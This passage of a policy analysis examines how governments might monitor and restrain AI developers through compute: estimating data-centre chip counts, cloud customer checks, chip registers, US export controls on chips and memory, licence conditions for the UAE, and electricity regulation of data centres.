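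So if the guess about the chips is wrong, the true figure could be more than double the estimate or just over half of it. The highest figure is unlikely because Huawei has little reason to fill its own site with smuggled Nvidia chips, but the same uncertainty would matter much more at a Chinese site with a different owner. The researchers also assume that the racks are about 76% full, a published average for the surrounding district. If Huawei's racks were completely full, the figure of 81,000 would rise to about 107,000.

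Comparing sites by their electricity alone can be just as misleading. Elon Musk said in July 2025 that the first batch of chips at xAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, would be 550,000 Nvidia GB200s and GB300s. At 2 kilowatts each, those would draw about 1.1 gigawatts, six to seven times as much as Horinger, but would provide 17 times as much compute, equivalent to about 1.4 million H100s.

Outside estimates can also correct a company's own claims. In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 was running as the world's first gigawatt training cluster, but Epoch AI looked at satellite images and found enough cooling for only about 350 megawatts.

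### Who is using the chips, and for what?

Even if Epoch AI is exactly right that Huawei owns the chips at Horinger, the user could be any customer of Huawei's cloud business.

We also wouldn't know whether the chips were training a new model or answering users' questions, because the site would look the same from above. At 40% of their theoretical speed, a typical rate for training, 81,000 H100-equivalents could do about 2.5 × 10²⁶ calculations in 90 days if they all worked on one model. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report any training run above 10²⁶, so the site could train a model large enough that it would have had to be reported under that order.

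Electricity use gives some clues about whether a data centre is training models or serving users. Training makes thousands of chips start and stop together, which Meta reported could change a data centre's power demand by tens of megawatts in an instant. When a data centre serves users, its power use rises and falls more gradually over the day. But ordinary billing meters average over 15 minutes or more, which hides the sudden swings, and operators increasingly use batteries to smooth them. The difference is also getting harder to see because reinforcement learning is now a large part of training. In it, a model spends much of its time writing answers for a program to score, which looks a lot like serving users.

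The most direct source of information is the developer. Under the EU's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks if a model it offers in the EU passes 10²⁵ calculations in training. The Commission has to trust the company's figures, and the rule does not cover models that developers keep for themselves or sell only outside the EU. An American executive order had reporting rules that also covered large computing clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

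### What customer checks would add

Cloud companies know who pays them, how many chips each customer rents and for how long. Until recently, the US government had little authority to demand this information for export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could therefore legally rent one in another country.

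The rule of 19 November 2026 narrows that exemption. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on chip shipments. Morrison Foerster explain that advanced chips now need a licence if the seller knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

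"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, and

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

That is fewer than a hundred servers, drawing about 1 megawatt, so the rule covers customers much smaller than any satellite could identify. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a large customer between its buildings.

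The rule gives operators a strong reason to find out who owns their large customers. It doesn't give the government a list of those customers, because BIS learns about them mainly from licence applications. A Chinese company could also rent through a front company with no visible Chinese parent, or rent 700 chips from each of several unrelated operators. Splitting the chips between operators would make it hard to train a large model, since the chips would be far apart, but it would work well enough for serving users.

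### What a chip register would add

Huizenga's amendment would allow the Commerce Department to keep a register of every exported AI chip, with its location and current user. Rehman wants the register to be compulsory, partly because it could later help to verify an international treaty on AI. The register would also make smuggling harder to hide, since an inspector could compare it with the chips in a building.

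But the amendment exempts chips inside the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is, so the US government would learn very little from it about what its own developers are doing. It also wouldn't cover the Huawei chips at Horinger. And "current user" might mean only the cloud company that operates the servers.

Cost is probably the weakest objection to such a register. The amendment doesn't direct Commerce to require physical changes to the chips, and inspectors don't have to check every chip. If 1% of a site's chips are missing, an inspector who looks for 300 randomly chosen serial numbers has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). That takes a few people a day or two, even at a site with 100,000 chips. The paperwork would still burden small cloud companies more than large ones.

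The security objection is more serious. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that location checks would create new weaknesses in the chips and in the systems that depend on them. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill forbids kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. This overstates the text, which says only that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a kill switch, and leaves Commerce's other powers unchanged. Foster already plans a stricter bill, under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate and would have to prove it had one before connecting.

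Even without a kill switch, software that reports a chip's location gives attackers one more thing to exploit. Buyers may also distrust it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied the allegation. Audits avoid this problem because they add nothing to the chip.

Privacy is harder to protect, because the most useful information is also the most sensitive. Data on how heavily a customer is using its chips could reveal when it is about to release a model. A register of every large AI site would interest spies and saboteurs. Foreign governments may also object to their companies' details going to Washington, and Huizenga's amendment requires Commerce to make allowances for countries whose laws restrict this. A cloud company could reduce these risks by reporting only customers above a certain size, and disclosing how many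 chips they rent and for how long but nothing about their data.

These customer checks don't work when the developer and the cloud company are the same. Google, Meta and xAI train models in their own data centres, so no outside cloud company could report on them. To learn how they use their chips, a government would have to require them to report it and send inspectors to check.

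## How much leverage do export controls on chips and memory give?

Export controls give the United States a lot of leverage over how much compute China can get, some over the Gulf states, and hardly any over developers based in America. Even against China, they work slowly when buyers can stockpile, and the United States needs other governments to cooperate because it controls only part of the supply chain.

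### Who can withhold what

| Government | What it can withhold | When AI chip supply would fall | Main reason to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | AI chips, design software, many chipmaking tools | At once for chips, years for tools | Lost sales |
| Netherlands | Lithography machines and their servicing | Months to years | ASML's sales to China |
| Japan | Other chipmaking tools and chemicals | Months to years | Toolmakers' sales to China |
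| Taiwan | Logic dies and packaging | At once | Relies on the US for defence |
| South Korea | HBM | About two months | Its chipmakers need US tools |
| China | Minerals, access to its market | When buyers' stocks run out | Lost exports, fewer chips for its own AI companies |

Taiwan and South Korea could do the most damage in the shortest time, but both mostly help enforce US policy. In June 2025, for example, Taiwan began requiring permits for exports to Huawei and SMIC.

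China refines nearly all the world's gallium and most of its rare earths. It responded to the US controls of December 2024 by restricting exports of critical minerals to American military users, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024). In April 2025 it began to require licences for seven rare earths, and within weeks Ford halted a Chicago car factory for lack of magnets. AI developers kept working, so minerals are a poor tool for slowing a particular developer, but they do put pressure on the US government. In November 2025 China suspended a much wider set of mineral controls for a year. In return, the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its trade blacklist, the Entity List, to the subsidiaries of listed companies.

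### How a US rule reaches goods made abroad

US export law still applies to a product after its first sale. If Nvidia sends a chip to Malaysia, the owner needs a US licence to send it on to China.

The United States controls goods made by foreign companies through the foreign direct product rule, which covers listed items made with American technology, software or equipment. SK Hynix makes HBM in South Korea using some American machines, so it needs a US licence to sell HBM to a Chinese buyer, even though no American company takes part in the sale.

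In December 2024 the United States extended its controls on chipmaking tools, claiming authority over any foreign tool that contains a chip made with US technology. Almost every modern machine contains one, and AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) concludes that the rule covers the entire supply chain outside China.

The US government fines foreign companies that break these rules or cuts them off from American technology. That is a serious threat to SK Hynix, which needs American tools, but not to Huawei, which has already lost access to most of them.

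The rules also exempt companies from Japan, the Netherlands and other countries with similar controls. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* describes the exemptions as a reward for cooperation. But the exemptions leave part of the decision about what China can buy to governments whose companies earn a lot there. Tokyo Electron, a Japanese chip-equipment maker, gets 45% of its revenue from China. After Japanese lobbying, the United States kept CXMT, China's main hope for producing HBM, off the Entity List. Japanese and Dutch companies can also still sell older lithography machines to China.

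### The controls since 2022

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US bars sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's A100, and of tools for advanced chip factories |
| July–September 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands start to license some chipmaking tools |
| October 2023 | The US extends its ban to chips that Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2022 limits |
| December 2024 | The US restricts HBM and more tools, and adds 140 companies to the Entity List |
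| January 2025 | The US publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that it never enforces |
| April–July 2025 | The US stops sales of Nvidia's weakened H20 chip to China, then allows them again |
| January 2026 | The US begins to consider H200 sales to China case by case |
| November 2026 | The US restricts remote access by Chinese companies and formally withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule |

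The first controls banned a chip only if it was both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections and kept selling. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* says that officials overrated connection speed as a chokepoint and failed to see how easily companies could get around the limit. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which were among these modified chips.

The frequent changes since then also weaken the controls. Washington banned the H20 and allowed it again within three months, which gives Chinese companies good reason to find a Chinese supplier even while American chips are on sale. US officials have also disagreed. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. But BIS says that the Treasury and the National Security Council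 wrote the November rule, which BIS issued.

### The H200 needed two permissions

The January 2026 rule dropped the presumption that the United States would refuse to license the H200 for China. The conditions, in the Federal Register (2026), are strict:

- Nvidia must certify that the exports won't delay any American customer's order.
- Total shipments to China can't exceed half of what Nvidia ships to American customers of the same product.
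- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States.
- The buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they have to pass through the United States, where the government collects a 25% tariff.

Beijing then refused most of the chips. Kessler told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), although the United States had by then licensed a wider group of buyers. In August China began to grant import licences case by case. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that ByteDance and Tencent each had US permission for up to 100,000 chips, but that most of those had to stay outside the Chinese mainland. It is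 unclear where they could go, because the US rule still presumes refusal for Chinese companies' data centres abroad, though it treats Hong Kong as part of China.

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume. She gave no reason (Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). The official summary of the November rule doesn't mention withdrawing the January policy, so the United States could presumably still license sales.

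If an H200 costs $25,000–30,000, which is a guess, $2.4 billion bought 80,000 to 96,000 chips. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so those chips have roughly a tenth of the computing power of the chips Huawei will make in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations had considered a case where China bought 3 million H200s in 2026, which would have given it more computing power than it could otherwise make until 2028 or 2029. Actual sales were about 3% of that number. The US and Chinese governments could each block the trade, and China's limit turned out to be tighter.

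### Renting turned out to matter more than buying

Chinese companies could legally rent banned chips in other countries until November 2026. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, and that some of this training may have taken place in data centres abroad. The article doesn't describe the evidence.

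The same article reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November rule could cost Nvidia $44–62 billion in data centre revenue next year. That is about five or six times what H200 sales would bring in if they continued at the autumn rate. At $40,000 each, that sum would buy 1.1 to 1.6 million of Nvidia's B300s. Even if half of it went on networking and other equipment, the rest would buy chips equivalent to about 1.4 to 1.9 million H100s, more than Huawei's total output in 2026.

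Kress expects no loss of revenue because other customers are waiting for the chips. If Kress is right, the rule will reduce Chinese companies' compute without reducing the world's total, as a selective restriction should. The shortage also makes the rule easier for the United States to maintain, because a control on a sold-out product costs the seller little.

The rule has some gaps. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses what people see on shopping sites and social media, but the chips that run those systems can also run language models. It also applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, so it doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026, would address this second gap by giving the Commerce Department explicit authority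 over remote access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

Other bills concern enforcement. The Chip Security Act would require location checks, and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay whistleblowers out of smugglers' fines. For now, the Bureau of Industry and Security relies partly on threats. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing.

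### The memory rule of December 2024

The export rule on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) took about two years to have much effect, because Chinese companies had time to stockpile. This should have been an easy case for export controls, since China could hardly make HBM and three foreign companies controlled 97% of production.

The United States announced the rule on 2 December 2024 and enforced it from the 31st, after nine months of signals that it was coming. AI Frontiers reports that Huawei and Baidu had already stockpiled 6 million stacks of Samsung's HBM, and that Chinese companies bought another 7 million in the final month. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so this was enough for

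13 million / 8 ≈ 1.6 million chips.

A stockpile delays the effect of a restriction by roughly its size divided by yearly use. Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, so enough memory for 1.6 million chips would last about two years at that rate. That fits Epoch AI's model, in which the stockpile runs out during 2026.

If the rule had taken effect on the day it was announced, China would have had 7 million fewer memory stacks, enough for 875,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. Huawei's shortage would therefore have begun about a year earlier.

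These numbers are rough, because some stacks went to other Chinese companies or into chips that failed, and AI Frontiers, which published the figures, wants tighter controls. But the supply of logic dies suggests that the stockpile estimate is about right. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, TSMC illicitly made nearly 3 million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. A 910C needs two, so those dies were enough for almost 1.5 million chips, though many would have been useless if the memory rule had come earlier.

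The rule should first do serious damage in late 2026, and Huawei has been raising its prices sharply. But the worldwide memory shortage would have pushed up prices anyway, so the increases don't show how much of the damage comes from the rule.

Chinese companies also stockpiled equipment. CXMT probably has enough to expand HBM production through 2026 or 2027, so the restrictions on tools will affect it only after that. The rule also left out machines for hybrid bonding, which joins memory layers without solder and which future generations of HBM will probably need.

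AI Frontiers recommends announcing future controls with almost no warning, even if allies object. That would prevent stockpiling, but the United States needs those allies to stop their own toolmakers from selling to China. Acting without warning is probably worth the friction with allies for HBM, which one buyer can stockpile by the million in a month, but less so for lithography machines, which ASML delivers slowly and has to service for years.

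### Could smuggling undo the controls?

Smugglers bring both HBM and finished Nvidia chips into China, but nobody has a reliable count. Some suppliers also exploited a gap in the 2024 rule, which covers HBM only when it is sold separately. They attached the HBM loosely to very simple processors so that buyers could remove it. SemiAnalysis thinks this has stopped, because the revenues of the companies involved have returned to normal.

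Spending on enforcement is small compared with the trade it covers. In February 2026, AI Frontiers urged Congress to give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) the $303 million that the president had requested, a 60% increase. The full $303 million would buy about 7,600 of Nvidia's B300 chips.

Epoch AI tested how much smuggled HBM could help Huawei in an extreme case for 2028. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's compute output would be about 1% of Nvidia's. If it also smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply, it would have eleven times as much memory, and its output would rise to about

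1% × (1 + 10) = 11%.

Smugglers would need to bring in ten times as much usable HBM as China produces in 2028, not ten times what they bring in now. Nvidia should have about eleven times as much HBM as Huawei that year, so the smuggled amount would equal roughly nine tenths of Nvidia's supply, which would be impossible to hide.

Even then Huawei would be far behind, because its chips deliver much less compute per gigabyte of memory, largely due to the controls on lithography machines. If Nvidia's next chips carry as much memory as TrendForce expects, Huawei would reach about 17% instead of 11%.

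Smuggled finished chips are a more serious problem because they contain Nvidia's logic dies. One B300 does as much computation as five Ascend 950s.

### Do controls make China self-sufficient sooner?

The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the controls are working and should stay. In December 2025 it estimated that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's chip production by 2027 would leave the company with less than half of Nvidia's output. It sees compute as the only part of AI where the United States clearly leads, with China equal or ahead in data, talent and electricity. On that view, large sales of good American chips would ease China's main shortage.

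The main objection to export controls is that they shield Chinese chipmakers from American competition, as a tariff would. A company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei and pay its own engineers to make the software work. Huawei gets revenue, feedback and better software, which makes it easier for the next customer to switch. Eventually China no longer needs American chips, and the United States has lost both the market and the leverage. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, made a version of this argument for years.

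The events of 2026 count against the simplest form of the objection to export controls, which is that selling American chips to China would keep it dependent on them. The Chinese government turned most of those chips away. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that China would rather build demand for its own chips than rely on better ones from Nvidia. Selling to China may therefore not slow its drive for self-sufficiency, because China can refuse to buy.

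The same events cast doubt on the Council on Foreign Relations' earlier claim that China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. China then got permission to buy the H200 and still refused most of them. It may have been holding out for Blackwell chips, but the simpler explanation is that it wanted to protect Huawei.

More customers also don't help Huawei much at the moment, because it can't make enough chips for its current customers. Controls on tools and memory keep its output low. The controls create a market for Chinese toolmakers, but Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

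The objection is therefore right about finished chips but mostly wrong about tools and HBM this decade. Controls on finished chips probably speed up Chinese self-sufficiency a little, but they deprive China of far more compute than its own industry can replace before 2030. After that the balance is much harder to predict, and if China builds its own lithography machines, it won't go back to depending on ASML.

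In theory, the United States could keep China dependent by selling it chips while withholding the means to make them. AI Frontiers notes that this was part of the reasoning behind the H200 decision. The strategy failed because China was unwilling to buy the chips.

### Chips for the Emirates, with conditions

The United Arab Emirates wants to buy US chips and has the money, and no other supplier could deliver nearly enough. The United States can therefore ask for something in return for each export licence.

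The conditions fall under four headings:

| Condition | What the United States has asked for or granted |
|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 500,000 advanced chips a year in a 2025 draft agreement, and up to 35,000 for the Emirati company G42 in its first large licence |
| Location | A campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned size of 5 gigawatts |
| Operator | About four fifths of the chips for American companies and one fifth for G42, in the draft |
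| Duties | Security measures, reporting, safeguards against diversion to China, and matching investment in American data centres |

G42's licence covers about 88,000 H100-equivalents. That is roughly as much compute as all the H200s China bought the following autumn, but only 7% of the yearly volume in the draft agreement. Approving chips in small batches makes sense if the aim is leverage, because the buyer has to behave well to get the next batch.

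The choice of operator probably matters most. If Microsoft runs a data centre in Abu Dhabi, the US government can still give Microsoft orders under American law after the chips have arrived. If G42 runs it, the United States has to rely on G42's promises and on threatening to withhold more chips.

That threat has already changed a developer's conduct as well as its chip supply, most clearly in the case of G42. The company had close ties to Chinese companies, including Huawei. Under American pressure, it promised to remove Chinese equipment and sold its Chinese investments, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. G42 also wanted Microsoft's money and expertise, so access to chips may not have been its only reason for making these changes.

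If a government refused further licences, the chips already delivered would keep running, but their value would fall quickly. At the recent pace of growth in the world's compute, a country whose own stock stops growing loses about 84% of its share in two years, so a buyer that hopes to lead in AI has to care about future supply.

The United States has offered a similar bargain elsewhere since October 2024. Data centres in some countries can get advance approval if they meet strict physical and cybersecurity standards, so exporters do not need a separate licence for each shipment (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*).

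The Emirates has leverage too. It has promised to invest heavily in the United States, and an administration that wants the money will hesitate to block chip exports. The published terms mainly protect American technology and bring in investment. They don't limit what kind of model developers may train on the chips or require anyone to test it for dangerous abilities. The United States could add such terms to a licence, but it would then be asking more of an Emirati developer than of its own.

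### Why American developers are mostly out of reach

The law behind US export controls covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. A server shipped from Taiwan to Texas needs no US export licence, because it is entering the United States. US export controls matter more than any other country's, but they don't apply to most of the world's AI compute because it is already in the United States.

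US policy also deliberately protects American developers' chip supply. The H200 rule requires Nvidia to show that sales to China won't delay an American order. The November rule exempts American companies from its new licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. Controls that keep chips from Chinese buyers also leave more for American ones.

One export rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have applied directly to what American developers make. It put the weights of the most advanced closed models (the numbers a model learns in training) on the list of controlled exports, so a developer would have needed a licence to move them to many countries. Morrison Foerster point out that the November rule removed this category. Even if the United States had enforced the control, it would have limited where a company could run its model but not how the company trained it.

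American developers are more exposed to export controls when they build abroad. OpenAI needs licensed chips for its Abu Dhabi campus, so the US government could attach conditions to the licences. But a developer that disliked the conditions could build in the United States instead, if it could get enough electricity there.

Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could in principle use export controls to put pressure on American developers, but they have strong reasons not to, and they would struggle to target a single developer. TSMC and SK Hynix sell chips and memory to Nvidia, so neither Taiwan nor South Korea could easily cut off OpenAI without cutting off Nvidia's other customers. A Dutch ban on selling lithography machines to TSMC would be even less targeted, and would take years to reduce the number of chips.

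The United States would need a different law to restrict chips for a developer at home. The Defense Production Act lets the president decide who gets scarce goods first when national defence requires it, so a president could try to make one AI company wait behind other buyers for chips. The company would almost certainly sue, and it could keep using the chips it already had.

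## Can a government restrain a developer through electricity?

An American state or county can stop a new data centre, and when one does, the reason is usually noise, water or electricity bills. The federal government has less power to stop one, and at present it wants data centres connected faster. No US authority currently seems to make electricity supply depend on how a developer trains or tests its models. A state legislature could probably pass such a rule, but energy regulators and utilities have little authority to write one.

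### Who decides

The Federal Power Act gives the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) authority over wholesale electricity sales and transmission between states, but a data centre is normally a retail customer. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) confirms that states keep control of the terms of retail sales to large loads, which companies may make those sales, and where a project can be built. Texas has even more authority, because wholesale sales within its grid don't count as interstate commerce.

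| Authority | What it controls | What it can do to a new data centre |
|---|---|---|
| FERC | Wholesale sales, interstate transmission | Set the rules for studying its effect on the grid |
| Regional grid operator | Grid planning and operation | Require upgrades, tell utilities to cut demand in a shortage |
| State legislature and utility commission | Retail sales, local distribution | Impose special prices, duties or a pause |
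| Utility | The physical connection | Delay it if the grid can't carry the load |
| Local planning board | Land use | Refuse the site |
| Environmental regulator | Air pollution | Refuse or limit on-site generation |

### The federal orders of June 2026

In October 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, directed FERC to consider national rules for connecting large loads. On 18 June 2026 FERC responded with orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates, which cover PJM's region, the Midwest, the central states, California, New York and New England. FERC told PJM that its tariff, which sets its prices and terms of service, appeared "unjust and unreasonable" because it lacked a clear process for studying large loads.

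Each operator had 60 days to defend its tariff or propose changes. FERC asked them to address five matters:

- quicker applications and studies
- protection for other customers from the cost of grid upgrades
- rules for data centres that share a site with a power plant or generate their own electricity
- new services for customers willing to limit their use of the grid
- joint studies of power plants and the large loads near them

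FERC wanted operators to finish their studies within 60 to 90 days of a request. It suggested defining a large load as a new business customer that needs at least 50 megawatts at one site and connects at more than 69 kilovolts. Each operator had 30 days to report how its region would get enough power plants, and all six filed on 20 July (Runge and Czepiel, 2026, *Summary of ISO/RTO Informational Reports on Resource Adequacy for Large Loads*).

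The orders did not themselves change any tariff, as the law firm Foley points out in *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. FERC also told operators to avoid disrupting existing deals. But Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act, according to Howland (2026) in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*. Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, judged that FERC had done less than the Trump administration wanted. FERC claimed authority over the studies but left open how far its authority extends over other parts of the process.

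The replies were due on 17 August, but operators could ask for a delay of up to 90 days (Climate Solutions Law, 2026). They filed their proposals on 16 November, the first working day after a full 90-day delay would have ended. *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) describes five operators' proposed changes as sweeping. PJM proposed to study large loads and power plants together in a one-year review, while others concentrated on flexible demand, customers who bring their own power supply, and clearer costs (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

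PJM's one-year review would take at least four times as long as the studies FERC had in mind, though it would also cover the power plants. It could still save time if it replaced several separate studies.

FERC says the purpose of its orders is "speed to power". Even requirements that look restrictive, such as deposits, serve that purpose by discouraging speculative applications.

### Refusing or delaying a connection

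A utility with a local monopoly generally has to serve every customer in its area on reasonable terms. It can make a data centre wait until new lines or transformers are ready, but it can't refuse to connect it because it disapproves of the company.

In November 2025, PJM's independent market monitor filed a complaint asking FERC to let PJM, the grid operator, keep large loads waiting until the region had enough power plants and transmission lines to serve them. FERC denied the complaint on procedural grounds, RTO Insider reports, so it did not settle whether a grid operator could have that authority.

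The federal government does have direct control over electricity supply in one part of the country, because it owns the Tennessee Valley Authority. The president appoints the utility's board, which votes on requests above 100 megawatts. In November 2024 the board approved 150 megawatts for xAI's first Memphis site. A president who wanted to delay a developer there could appoint board members who agreed, but they would still need a legally defensible reason.

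### Special tariffs and deposits

Since 2025, AEP Ohio, a large utility, has required new data centres above 25 megawatts to pay for up to 12 years for at least 85% of the capacity they request, even if they use less. Requests then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Most of the projects that disappeared were probably speculative, since a developer with a real customer could expect to use the power.

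Other utilities are adding similar terms. In December 2025, Delmarva Power proposed a separate class for customers that use 25 megawatts or more, with an application process for those that use at least 50 megawatts.

These charges do little to restrain a rich developer. The Texas deposit, for example, is about 0.15% of the cost of a one-gigawatt site. A state could set a much higher charge, but it would have to justify the amount to a court or a utility commission. Regulators normally base charges on the cost of serving a customer, which would rule out a charge meant to discourage AI training.

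### Curtailment in an emergency

In August 2026, PJM filed a plan to cut some data centres' power first in a shortage. The plan would have applied from June 2027 to new large loads of 50 megawatts or more that hadn't brought their own new generation. According to PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026), PJM would first warn utilities that power was running low, then instruct them to reduce demand, and the utilities would cut the new large loads first. PJM told POWER Magazine that the cuts would happen only when conditions on the day required them.

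FERC rejected most of PJM's plan on 9 October, finding that it intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). Gayed (2026), in *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*, quotes FERC's objection that the plan would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed". Gayed recommends stocks to investors, but the legal point matches what FERC wrote in June about state control of retail sales. FERC rejected a tariff from Tri-State, a wholesale electricity supplier, for a similar reason in 2025, according to New York's grid operator (NYISO, 2025).

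FERC kept two parts of PJM's plan, the 50-megawatt definition and a register of large loads. PJM will know more about its biggest customers but can't choose which of them to cut. SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the ruling leaves the issue largely to the states.

Customers can still agree to curtailment in exchange for other benefits. In June, FERC approved a service in the Southwest Power Pool that connects large loads faster if they accept power cuts when the grid is strained (Howland 2026, *FERC approves SPP non-firm, large-load transmission service*).

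Texas can impose curtailment because the state controls both retail and wholesale electricity sales. Its Senate Bill 6, from 2025, covers customers of 75 megawatts or more. Those that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut them off when ERCOT orders emergency blackouts. During an emergency, ERCOT can also tell large customers with enough backup generation to use it or reduce their demand.

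The effect on AI work is small. Suppose a state cuts a data centre off completely for 100 hours a year, which is a lot for an emergency measure:

100 / 8,760 ≈ 1.1% of its running time.

If a developer has to shut down for 100 hours a year, it loses 1.1% of its computing time, which puts it about four and a half days behind at the recent rate of growth in compute. If those hours come in 25 blocks of four, and stopping and restarting wastes another hour each time, the loss rises to 1.4%.

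The real loss would often be smaller still. In a 2025 test in Phoenix, the start-up Emerald AI cut the power use of a 256-chip cluster by 25% for three hours by slowing less urgent jobs. A site with enough backup generators would not have to stop at all. During a winter storm in January 2026, the US Energy Department authorised ERCOT and other grid operators to call on data centres' backup generators, which helped the grid without requiring the data centres to stop work.

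Refusing to connect a site to the grid takes away far more running time than curtailing its power for short periods. A site that waits a year for power loses all 8,760 hours, about as much as it would lose in 88 years of curtailment at 100 hours a year. To take away a fifth of a connected site's running time, a government would have to cut it off for about 1,750 hours, or 73 full days, every year, which would be hard to describe as emergency management.

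### Limits on generating power on site

A developer that can't get a grid connection may build its own power station, and governments have fewer ways to stop that. If the site has no link to the grid, neither the grid operator nor the utility has to approve its electricity supply. An environmental regulator can refuse an air-quality permit for gas turbines because of the pollution, but not because of how the chips are used.

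xAI shows how easily a company can get round one regulator. It needed a permit from local officials for the turbines at its first Memphis site. For its second, Colossus 2, xAI put turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where the state let them run as temporary equipment for up to a year without the usual permit.

Developers that want both a grid connection and their own generation are easier to regulate. In Texas, a new large load generally needs the utility commission's approval to take power directly from an existing power plant, and the commission can attach conditions. FERC has also found fault with PJM's rules on netting, which let some customers subtract their own generation from the demand they pay for, according to Troutman Energy Report (2026). It also set terms for three new transmission services for customers who limit what they draw from the grid. The two FERC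 decisions make on-site power more expensive in some cases and more predictable in others, but neither is meant to prevent it.

### Moratoria

Local governments can stop approving data centres altogether, usually for six months to a year while they write new planning rules. St Charles, Missouri, passed a one-year moratorium in August 2025 after residents objected to a project near the wells that supply the city's water.

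There is no official count of moratoria. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, estimated that local opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects between late March and June 2025, compared with $64 billion in the previous eleven months. Those totals also include projects that were refused permits or that developers withdrew, and delayed projects may still go ahead.

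By February 2026, legislators in at least six states had proposed statewide moratoria on data centres. Maine's legislature passed one that spring for those above 20 megawatts, but the governor vetoed it because it made no exception for a project at a former paper mill. The pause in Texas since August 2026 is probably the largest. Loudoun County's also matters more than most because so many data centres are already there.

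The usual reasons for a moratorium on data centres are higher electricity bills, water use, noise, diesel fumes and the loss of farmland. Concern about AI itself is rarely among them, but in March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt construction of new AI data centres until Congress passes safeguards on AI. The bill has little chance of passing in the present Congress.

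A moratorium applies to everyone who wants to build in the area, so it can't single out a developer, and it normally doesn't affect existing data centres. Developers can also build just outside the area. In August 2025 Tucson's city council unanimously rejected Project Blue, a large data centre project that needed the city to annex its site. The developer kept the site, which stayed outside the city, changed the cooling system to use less water, and won state approval for its electricity contract that December. States can overrule local governments too, as West Virginia did with a 2025 law that stops counties and towns from regulating certain large data centres.

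### Could a state tie power to safety?

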